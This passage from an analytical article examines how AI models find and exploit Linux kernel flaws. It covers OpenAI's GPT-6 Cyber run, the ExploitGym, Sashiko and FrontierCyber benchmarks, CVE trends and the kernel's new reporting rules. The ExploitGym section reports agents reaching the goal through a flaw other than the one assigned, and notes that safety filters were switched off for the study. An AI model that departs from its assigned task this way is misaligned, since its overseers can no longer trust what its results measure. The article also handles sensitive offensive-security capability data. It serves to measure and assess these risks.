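| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | not given | not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | about $514,000 | about $3,100 |
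| October 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

(The last two rows count distinct flaws. For June, OpenAI gave only the number of exploits.)

Under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities", OpenAI presents this as an effect of the model. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its run also cost much more. The increase is the product of two factors, the growth in spending and the growth in flaws per dollar:

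948 / 166 = (1,213,430 / 514,000) × (3,096 / 1,280) ≈ 2.36 × 2.42 ≈ 5.7.

At the same cost per flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol would have exploited about 390 flaws for the price of the October run. The number would probably have been lower, because a search usually gets to the easier flaws first. But the higher spending was partly a result of the better model. When more candidates survive the early stages, more reach the later stages, where the system has to write exploits and patches, so the effect of the budget can't be separated cleanly from the effect of the model's ability.

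OpenAI's two runs used the same software, according to Bot Mutiny, unlike Heelan's and noperator's tests of o3 and GPT-5. The two runs still differed in three other ways.

Fikar points out that GPT-6 Cyber found more flaws even though developers had repaired some between July and October. The repairs may have made little difference, since a kernel with at least 948 exploitable flaws would not have run out of them after developers fixed 166. New code added in those months also brought new flaws.

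OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for security work, while GPT-5.6 Sol was not the security version of its generation. In June OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more capable and more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, meaning that it refused fewer requests. If GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes declined to write an exploit, part of the gap between it and GPT-6 Cyber would come from refusals rather than lesser ability. GPT-6 Cyber also outperforms GPT-5.6 Cyber, the older generation's security version, on the ExploitGym benchmark, so special training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

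API prices also differ from model to model, so the cost per flaw measures what a customer would pay, but not how much computing each model needed.

Two runs over the same kernel could in principle show how many flaws are left. Suppose that *u* of July's 166 flaws were still in the kernel in October, and that the October run found *m* of them again. It would then have found a share *m*/*u* of a group of flaws that it had no hand in choosing. If it found other exploitable flaws at the same rate, their total number would be about

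948 × *u* / *m*.

If the October run found 80% of the remaining July flaws again, the total would be about 1,200, and most would already be on OpenAI's list. If it found only 25%, the total would be about 3,800. Both estimates would be too low, because a flaw that is easy for one model to find is usually easy for the next, so the runs overlap more than they would by chance. Neither gagarin0 nor OpenNET reports the overlap, which would help answer Tarreau's question from March about whether people were clearing a finite backlog of old bugs.

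### What happened to the flaws and patches

Several headlines gave the impression that OpenAI had already repaired the kernel. Leong wrote that it had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, and Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) has "found and patched". The pipeline wrote 948 patches, but only the kernel's developers can add them to the kernel. gagarin0 gives the state of the 948 flaws when OpenAI finished the study:

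- Developers had fixed 61 flaws (6.4%) in the main version of the kernel.
- Fixes for another 43 (4.5%) were waiting to go in.
- Developers were discussing a further 299 (31.5%) in public.
- The remaining 545 (57.5%) had no public fix or discussion.

The title of OpenAI's post refers to a thousand fewer paths to root, but about 890 of those paths were still open when the post was published. Even after a fix enters the main version of the kernel, it takes time to reach users, because each distribution has to build and ship its own update.

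The first three figures include flaws that other people had found and fixed independently, so they do not measure how many of the 948 were zero-days, meaning flaws the kernel's developers did not know about when the run found them. Some of the 403 flaws with a fix or a public discussion were probably known before October, and others became public only because OpenAI reported them. The other 545 may include flaws that someone had reported privately. The large overlap with other people's work is consistent with the duplicate reports that Tarreau described in the spring.

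The figures are also weak evidence of the patches' quality. Some of the 61 fixes came from other people, so developers accepted at most 61 of OpenAI's own patches, and nobody has counted how many they rejected or rewrote. Running an exploit again after patching is a useful test, since the exploit should no longer work, but it cannot show that the patch removes the cause of the flaw or that it breaks nothing else. A third of the patches in Kroah-Hartman's trial had been wrong, and the fix for Dirty Frag had opened or exposed Fragnesia.

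By early November, OpenAI had sent the kernel's developers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws. It planned to send the rest gradually as its reviewers finished with them. The kernel's security team was receiving five to ten reports a day in early 2026, so 948 reports would equal three to six months of its normal load. A report takes less work to handle if it comes with a tested exploit and a draft patch, but somebody who knows the code still has to read the patch. Fikar wrote that it was now up to the individual maintainers to review the patches and perhaps merge them.

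Sending reports slowly is also risky. The 342 flaws that were under discussion or had a fix waiting were visible to attackers before the kernel was repaired. In May, SiCk had taken only two days to turn a public fix for Dirty Frag into a working exploit. A successful exploit cost $359 on average, so an attacker with a comparable model could afford to try every flaw that developers mention in public.

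Few people had such a model in November 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk rules, one step above GPT-5.6 Cyber's "High", and at first restricted it to selected customers of a programme called Daybreak Red, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) and Bot Mutiny. The restriction gives the maintainers time, but it is hard to know how much, because GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws three months earlier without special training for security work.

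OpenAI wrote that maintainers were "moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities". That seems fair for the 104 flaws with a fix in the kernel or on its way, since the run took place only in October. Some of those fixes would have come anyway. The kernel's developers responded to the run mainly with patches, and less with public comment.

Around the same time, Linus Torvalds credited AI-written fixes in general with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that lets programs load small pieces of code into it, AI-written fixes had come to outnumber bug reports.

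## Tests that keep the task fixed and change the model

The number of flaws a search finds depends on the model, the budget, the software and the people running it. OpenAI's October run used the same pipeline as its July run but cost more than twice as much. Heelan gave three models the same prompt in 2025, but tested them on only one flaw. Larger tests of this kind appeared in 2026. The clearest results for the kernel come from ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit 193 known Linux flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exploited one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both came out in April, exploited 12 and 22 respectively.

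### ExploitGym: known flaws and a two-hour limit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 repaired flaws, of which 193 are in the kernel, 520 in ordinary programs and 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Some of the kernel flaws come from the kernelCTF contest, where someone has already exploited them. The others are serious memory errors and data races reported by syzbot.

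The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to write an exploit. The kernel runs in a virtual machine that holds a secret text. The agent has to submit this text, which a program can read only after breaking out of its sandbox and gaining full rights. An old kernel has many flaws, so another model then reads the record of the agent's work, and the exploit counts only if it used the assigned flaw.

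| Model | Kernel flaws exploited (of 193) | Kernel flaws still exploited with defences on | All flaws exploited (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 | 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The "defences" here are address randomisation and a restriction on user namespaces. User namespaces let an ordinary program act as administrator inside its own isolated space and so reach more kernel code.

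Each model ran inside a coding agent, usually its developer's own, so the table compares combinations of model and agent. But Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both ran in OpenAI's Codex. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good at exploiting kernel flaws, a gap as large as 1 to 12 would appear by chance less than one time in 250. However, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and Anthropic helped run the tests of both models.

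GPT-5.5 exploited 22 times as many kernel flaws as GPT-5.4 but cost 36% more per task, an average of $34.55 compared with $25.43, so higher spending does not explain the difference either. Wang and colleagues also gave the two Claude models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits in the whole benchmark, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours.

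Models can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped trying. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks. The companies had switched off their safety filters for the study; with OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress.

The rule about the assigned flaw also lowers the scores. Mythos Preview obtained the secret text in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the code for a new one.

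OpenAI later ran the benchmark itself. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, the models produced about 288 and 436 exploits respectively, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Both scores cover all kinds of software, so the overall score could have risen without the newer model being any better at exploiting the kernel.

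These two scores can be compared with each other, but not with earlier ones. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws in the original study. In June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, when both ran on a "new internal implementation" of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Cyber's score was still below the 39.5% from June, so the new version is evidently harder or stricter than the one OpenAI used then.

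In the August post, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests, such as writing chains of exploits, and GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with 95%. GPT-5.6 Sol must have complied more often in OpenAI's July kernel runs, since it exploited 166 kernel flaws, but refusals may well have lowered that count. Refusals can explain little of the gap between GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, because GPT-5.6 Cyber rarely refuses.

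### Sashiko: finding bugs in kernel patches

ExploitGym gives the agent a flaw to exploit, so it does not measure how well a model finds flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls Mythos Preview a big jump in exploitation but does not settle how much better it was at finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

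The closest example for the kernel is Sashiko, an automated reviewer that comments on every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. The kernel developer Roman Gushchin announced it in March 2026. *The Sashiko patch-review system* reports that he tested it on 1,000 recent bugs whose fixes carry a "Fixes:" tag, which names the change that introduced the bug. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 53.6% according to its documentation.

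The result shows that Sashiko could stop many bugs that otherwise get through review. It can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, though the documentation calls it better "in some sense". Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, but the test contains only bugs they missed, because a bug caught in review never enters the kernel and never needs a fix. Nobody knows how many of the bugs caught by reviewers Sashiko would have missed.

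The rate of false positives is much less certain. Sashiko's documentation puts it "well within" 20%, based on a limited manual check, and says most of the doubtful comments are in a grey zone. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute between two maintainers of the kernel's memory management. Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of their work and pointed out that about 60% of its reviews found a real bug. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that one review can contain several comments, so the share of correct comments is lower.

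How much lower depends on the number of comments. Suppose that each review has three comments, and that each comment is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that a review contains at least one correct comment is then

1 − (1 − *q*)³.

For this to equal 60%, *q* only has to be about 26%. The maintainer would then read about three wrong comments for each correct one, even though most reviews would contain something useful. Comments in the same review are probably not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

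Besides wasting time, a wrong comment may lead a developer to change correct code and add a new bug, as iabervon (2026) noted in *False positive identification rate*. A test that counts only the old bugs Sashiko finds would not detect this.

Gushchin's test could work well for comparing models, since anyone could run each new model on the same 1,000 changes. But both figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one set of prompts, which Gushchin developed from those of another kernel developer, Chris Mason.

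Other benchmarks made from kernel bugs test different skills. DAPLab's *kBench & kGym* (2024) has agents reproduce a kernel crash, work out its cause and patch it. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), which *Aftershock* (2026) cites, studies how well agents reproduce kernel flaws that are already public.

### Could small models have found what Mythos Preview found?

Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, extracted the faulty code behind two of the kernel flaws that Anthropic had described and showed it to eight small or inexpensive models. AISLE sells a system that works with models from several developers, so it benefits if the choice of model matters little.

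The first flaw was the overflow in FreeBSD's NFS server. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Most also worked out that the buffer had 96 bytes left. The second was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Finding it requires noticing that a comparison of two numbers can overflow. Only OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

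A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the models, which still called it vulnerable. Fort responded by running six of the models three times on each version:

| Model | Called the flawed version vulnerable | Called the repaired version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
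| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4 had failed this same test in 2024, and three of the six models failed it completely. Their most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative. The models still did more than GPT-4 often had, because they correctly explained the flaw in the original code. But a program that calls all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test.

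The false alarms matter because Fort proposes using cheap models to scan all the code. He argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" would find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Together the six models wrongly flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. If they flagged ordinary sound functions as often, and one function in a thousand were vulnerable, only about 0.15% of their reports would be correct. The real share is probably higher, because the repaired function copies data from the network and so looks more suspicious than most. Fort agrees that a system built on these models needs another stage to remove false reports.

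The main objection to Fort's test is that the models did not have to search for the flawed code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the test did not show that anyone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and find the same flaws. Fort had also said this, calling his results an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He disclosed that some prompts contained hints, including one to consider what happens when a number wraps around, which points directly to the mistake in the OpenBSD code.

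Fort answers that a good scaffold also narrows down the code before a model looks for flaws. Anthropic's scaffold does this by rating files and starting with the most promising ones. But a file is much larger than the function that Fort's models received, and the scaffold's ratings don't establish which file contains a flaw. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a maker of code-analysis tools, tested models on this harder task. Three leading commercial models and two open ones all failed to find two of the flaws from Anthropic's post unless Semgrep gave them "extremely revealing hints".

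### Searching with only a file name

A third test left more of the search to the models than Fort's did. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, used nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. Each model got the full source code from before the fix and the name of the file to examine. The model could read other files, but got no hint about the type of bug. Before including a bug, the author checked that Claude Opus could recognise it when told where to look.

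GPT-5.5 and the open model MiMo each found four of the nine bugs without a false report. A small version of Google's open Gemma 4 also found four, but it got more than one attempt at some of them because the software running it kept crashing. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four before it used up its $100 budget. The author had expected all the models to do better.

The test partly supports both sides. Open models did as well as GPT-5.5, so finding such bugs does not require the most expensive models. But much of the difficulty was in the search. Several models could identify each bug when told where it was and what to look for, while even the best missed more than half when they had to search a file.

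With a single run per bug, the scores are very uncertain. Four out of nine is consistent with a true success rate from 14% to 79%. The choice of bugs also favours Mythos Preview, because all nine are bugs it had already found, perhaps after many attempts. Another model might find bugs that Mythos Preview missed. Carlini's comparison of Opus 4.6 with older models had the same weakness.

In the same study, none of the models did better inside a full coding agent than with a few basic tools. Some did worse, and all cost more. Google's agent refused eight of the nine tasks. In the Princeton test that Carlini described, by contrast, Claude Code more than doubled the same model's score. Whether a full coding agent helps therefore depends on the task, which is another reason to keep the task fixed when comparing models.

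### How far open models are behind

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use their strongest security models. Open-weight models can't be restricted this way because anyone can download them, run them privately and strip their safeguards. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (listed in its *Open-weight models*).

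The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 security tasks and looked for the closed model with the most similar score. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete takeover required 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though it did so at a little over half the price.

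AISI's tasks cover general security skills, not the kernel. But Carlini used Opus 4.6 to find kernel flaws, so by June anyone with the necessary hardware could run a model of roughly similar skill. Opus 4.6 was weak at exploitation, however, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If a lag of six to seven months held, open models would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. Some evidence suggests they were getting close. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases and at about $1,000 each. Starting from a fix is easier than starting from the whole source code, but many kernel fixes are public for days or weeks before they reach users. With the same lag, an open model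 would match GPT-6 Cyber in about May or June 2027. Kernel developers would have until then to fix the flaws that OpenAI's run exposed, unless someone finds them by other means first.

### Do models and fuzzers find the same bugs?

If models found only flaws that fuzzers would soon have found, more reports would not mean a safer kernel. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examined this question for the JavaScript engine V8, as part of the work of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws. It compared Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, with BigSleep, a system built on language models. Both automatically check newly added V8 code and report to the same bug tracker.

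Which tool came out ahead depended on what Groß counted:

| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix and were not duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's total included many configuration mistakes that hardly affect security. Fuzzilli's second figure included crashes that looked different but had the same cause. The last row is the fairest comparison of the three, and the tools were nearly equal in it.

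About 25% of the vulnerabilities in the tracker were found by both Fuzzilli and BigSleep. Groß thinks this figure understates the true overlap. One likely reason is that the first tool to report a bug can get it fixed before the other finds it. Fuzzilli usually starts on new code within hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at about 60%. Even then, a large share could be found by only one of the two tools, and Groß recommends using both. He does not compare their costs, because nobody had tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

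These percentages may not apply to the kernel. Fuzzilli is a specialised tool, and V8 can be tested without special hardware, whereas the kernel fuzzer syzkaller is weak on drivers and on code that depends on earlier calls. Models may therefore add more to what fuzzing finds in the kernel than in V8. Copy Fail and the logoff flaw in ksmbd fit this, since fuzzing would probably have missed both. But syzkaller also finds many kernel bugs, including the ipset flaw that Mythos Preview later exploited. A better estimate would require checking a large set of flaws found by models, such as OpenAI's 948, against syzbot's records.

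### Flaws the models may have seen in training

A model tested on repaired flaws may have learned about them during training, because the description, the fix and sometimes a complete exploit are on the internet. This distorts comparisons between generations in particular, because newer models have usually trained on more recent data. A newer model could score higher on an old set of flaws even if it were no better at finding or exploiting new ones.

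ExploitGym is partly exposed to this problem, because its flaws from kernelCTF come with published exploits and detailed explanations that may be in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues think the problem is limited, since many of the other tasks have no public solution, and the model that judges each success is also supposed to reject copies of known exploits. If recent training data were enough, Opus 4.7 should have beaten Opus 4.6. It did not, which is some further reassurance. The risk is somewhat greater for OpenAI's November scores, because the benchmark had been public for about six months by then.

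A model can fail even a test it was trained on. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java exercise that is almost certainly in their training data. The code looks vulnerable but is safe, because it discards the user's input before using the result. Most of the models, including several of the largest, classified it as vulnerable.

Sashiko's 1,000 bugs were recent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data may have included some of the fixes. *Will It Mythos?* reduces this risk by using bugs that its author believes are newer than every model's training data, and by removing the project's history from the files. The models had internet access and could have looked up the bugs, though the author saw no sign that they had.

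The best protection is a task whose answer nobody knows yet. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and devices. Irregular, a security company that tested the model together with OpenAI, sets a goal for each challenge but plants no flaw. Some challenges may be solvable with a known flaw, but others require the model to find a new one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber, solved 86. GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, in targets including a database and a mobile device.

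Memory of published flaws can't explain those zero-days, and neither model is a special security version. But FrontierCyber is not a kernel test, and refusals may again have affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy and 17% of those rated hard, so either the ratings were poor or something other than difficulty held the model back. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

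## What the kernel's own records show, 2024 to 2026

News reports about AI and the kernel usually cite the number of CVEs, not benchmark scores. In August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman shared a chart showing a rise from about 500 CVEs per kernel release to more than 1,500 within a few releases. The increase is real, but the kernel project assigns CVEs to fixes, most of which matter little for security, and it was already issuing thousands of CVEs before models contributed much.

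### Why almost any fix can get a CVE

Until early 2024 other organisations decided which kernel bugs got CVEs. According to Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, they often did so in inappropriate ways and for inappropriate reasons, so the kernel's developers decided to take control of the numbers. In February 2024 the project became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may issue CVEs for its own software. It issued its first eight on 20 February, according to a message quoted by Greg KH (2024), in *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA*. (Greg KH is Kroah-Hartman.)

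The documentation also explains why there are so many CVE numbers. Every other program depends on the kernel, so almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell whether a bug is exploitable when it is fixed. The CVE team therefore assigns a number to any fix that might matter and does not rate its severity. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) gives the team's reasons, which are that a flaw nobody can reach on one machine may be trivial to exploit on another, and that a minor flaw may be one step in a longer attack.

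For the 6.7 series, the team's three members read every patch that entered the stable kernels, the versions that receive only fixes, and voted on each. A fix received a CVE if all three voted for it. If only two did, the team reviewed it again and discussed it. A repair to a broken LED driver, for example, would not receive a CVE. Of 16,514 commits the team reviewed in its first months, 863, or about 5%, received one.

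The team normally assigns a CVE only after a fix has reached a stable kernel, so the count covers flaws that have been fixed rather than all those found. Most of the 948 flaws that OpenAI exploited in October 2026 had no public fix in early November, so they would not have had CVEs yet.

### CVEs per year and per release

The kernel project published 4,451 CVEs in 2024. That made it the third-largest issuer that year, and it became the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. Flaws found by language models can't account for this jump. In 2024 models were still misclassifying repaired functions as vulnerable, and KernelGPT, one of the more successful systems of the time, led to only 11 CVEs.

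Kroah-Hartman's slides for *Linux in the land of LLMs* give a rate of 100 CVEs a week for 2025. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) gives a count for July 2026.

| Period | CVEs published | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,451 | 90 to 100 |
| 2025 | about 5,200 | about 100 |
| 1 to 23 July 2026 | 481 | about 146 |

By this measure the rate rose by only about half, but the early figures are inflated because the team also assigned CVEs to older fixes. As of early 2025, about 40% of the CVEs the project had issued carried numbers for 2019 to 2023. The project also issues CVEs in bursts, with 929 in February 2025 and 214 in March, so three weeks in July may not be typical.

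Kroah-Hartman's chart avoids some of this by sorting CVEs by kernel release. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives an average of about 500 CVEs per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0 on, and more than 1,500 for 7.2. The figure of 2,000 in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* was a projection for 7.3.

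Larger releases don't explain the increase. Torvalds accepted 13,412 commits in the 7.2 merge window, the two weeks in which new work enters a version, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. It was the busiest merge window since 6.7, which had 15,418 commits. Version 7.2 had 1,500 CVEs, or roughly one for every nine of these commits, compared with one for every 19 in Jones's count.

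The timing suggests that AI tools contributed a lot to the increase. Developers prepared version 7.0 between February and April 2026, when reports to the security team were turning from mostly wrong to mostly right. But the count would also rise if the CVE team got better at recognising fixes that qualify. In 2024 one of its members was already training a machine-learning model to spot the less obvious ones. A 2025 LWN article described how language models could help maintain the stable kernels, which involves reviewing about 100 patches a day.

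A second record, the "Fixes:" tags that mark bug fixes, supports a real increase in repairs. According to the blog hyrax.dev, the kernel developer Tony Luck found these tags on 29% of the commits in Linux 7.2, a new high. The developers who write the fixes add the tags, so the share does not depend on how the CVE team votes.

The largest single figure is 1,313 CVEs, all in the kernel, in the 29 September 2026 advisory from Debian, a widely used Linux distribution. The Arabic technology site مصدر إكس reported it in *Debian تُصدّر تحديث أمني ضخم* (2026). Debian's previous kernel update, *DSA-6477-1*, lists 13. The French government's cybersecurity team, CERT-FR, lists three for the update of 8 November in its notice *Multiples vulnérabilités dans le noyau Linux de Debian* (2026).

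Debian was probably catching up on a backlog in its September update, which lists CVEs with numbers from as far back as 2024 but moved the kernel only from version 6.12.107 to 6.12.111. At July's rate, the kernel project would have taken about nine weeks to publish 1,313 CVEs.

### How many of the CVEs matter

A distribution has to decide which of these fixes its users need urgently. The usual severity scores help little, according to Alsawaf, who works on the kernel at the Linux vendor CIQ. Copy Fail, for example, had an unremarkable score of 7.8 out of 10. Alsawaf had Anthropic's Claude models go through all 481 CVEs from July in stages, with the expensive work left for the last ones:

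1. Sonnet 4.6 screened the published information about each CVE and dismissed 214.
2. Sonnet then read the fixes for the other 267 and dismissed 204.
3. Opus 4.8 studied the source code around the remaining 63 and dismissed 36.
4. Opus tried to refute the findings on the last 27.

The final report singles out nine flaws, or 1.9% of the total, and finds that none is an emergency for everyone. One lets a virtual machine take over the computer that hosts it, but only on certain AMD servers with encrypted guest memory. Another requires an Intel network chip from around 2009 running in an unusual mode. The work cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. Repeated checks showed that two flaws the models had first rated as possible routes to root were harmless or much less serious.

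The other 472 include bugs that the kernel project's rules would not treat as security bugs. For example, the CVE team assigned CVE-2026-53334 to a bug that only root can trigger, by writing a module setting while the machine is running out of memory.

Nine is probably too low, though. The report calls CVE-2026-53359 a real use-after-free that is potentially useful for gaining privileges, but dismisses it because developers had already fixed it. The project normally issues a CVE only after there is a fix, so that reasoning would rule out almost all 481. Users need to know whether their own kernel has the fix. The models also judged whether flaws were exploitable by reading the code alone, which can mislead, as it nearly did with the FreeBSD flaw.

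### What the records reveal about AI's share

Since spring 2026, the kernel project has asked contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. The person who submits a change remains legally responsible for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. LWN counted 31 tagged commits in version 7.0 and 105 among the more than 12,000 waiting for 7.1. The first test version of 7.2 had 706, about 5% of its commits, according to a message in the discussion *coding-assistants*.

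Part of this growth may have come from more people learning of the rule. According to the same message, the rule is widely ignored, so the true share of AI-assisted commits is probably above 5%. But the tag does not measure how many flaws AI found. A tagged commit may add a feature instead of fixing a flaw. And if a model finds a flaw but a developer writes the fix by hand, the developer may see no reason to add the tag.

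For a time, the Assisted-by tag included the model's name and version, so it could have shown which models contributors used. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* later described the short form as the rule. The short form doesn't identify the model, so nobody can use it to test whether a new model led to more fixes.

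Some CVE records also credit an AI tool. Tom's Hardware mentions several that credit AI-assisted static analysis for flaws that Intel's security team then confirmed. Such credits prove that AI tools found particular flaws, but AI tools may also have found flaws whose records don't credit them.

Maintainers' statements suggest a larger role for AI than the tags do. Torvalds wrote that many of the fixes in a late test version of 7.2 were "the result of review by various AI tools", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. TechSpot says AI found most of the bugs discovered in recent releases, but gives no count.

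Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, came closest to giving a number. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches the networking maintainers handled for 7.3, or 216 to 324 patches, were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. But this is one maintainer's impression, and Kroah-Hartman wrote in the abstract of *LLMs and the kernel security process* that networking was "taking the brunt" of the AI reports. The patches Kicinski described were also unimportant, and many of them probably received no CVE.

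The share of kernel CVEs that AI tools found is therefore unknown. Subtracting the old average of 500 from the 1,500 for version 7.2 doesn't give the number that models found. Some of the additional 1,000 may be due to more people searching or to the CVE team counting more fixes, and models may have found some of the other 500.

### Duplicate reports and the new rules

On 17 May 2026 Torvalds complained that many people were running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs to the kernel's private security list. Because the list is private, they could not see one another's reports. Developers spent their time forwarding reports and telling people that the bugs had been fixed a week earlier, according to the blog post *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org*.

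Torvalds argued that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". Under the kernel's new rules, people who find a bug with AI should therefore report it publicly to the maintainers of the affected code. The report should be short, in plain text, and include a program that reliably triggers the bug. Torvalds also asked people to write a patch. The project now excludes bugs in kernel versions it no longer supports, in unfinished drivers it keeps separate, and in set-ups that only developers use. It also excludes attacks that work only under laboratory conditions, such as those that need billions of attempts.

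Requiring a program that triggers the bug should stop many false reports like those of 2025. But it also makes some real flaws harder to report, including race conditions like the logoff flaw that o3 found in ksmbd.

Torvalds's argument is strongest for flaws that anyone can find with a commercial model, and weaker for flaws that only a restricted model can find or that take a long guided search. So Qualys's decision to report the XFS flaw privately in July, two months after the new rules, seems reasonable.

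Secrecy also protects users less than it used to. In slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman gives the mean time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative number presumably means that attackers now exploit flaws, on average, before a fix is available.

Other measures reduce the work or speed it up. The security team has brought in more maintainers, and Sashiko comments on incoming patches. Kroah-Hartman runs a bug-finding system called Clanker T1000 on a desktop computer, then writes the fixes and submits them publicly himself. Developers also deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. TechSpot reports that this code contained dozens of flaws with CVEs, and deleting it also removed any undiscovered ones. Still, during work on 7.3, Kicinski wrote that the networking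 maintainers were "completely overwhelmed".

### Using the overlap to estimate what is left

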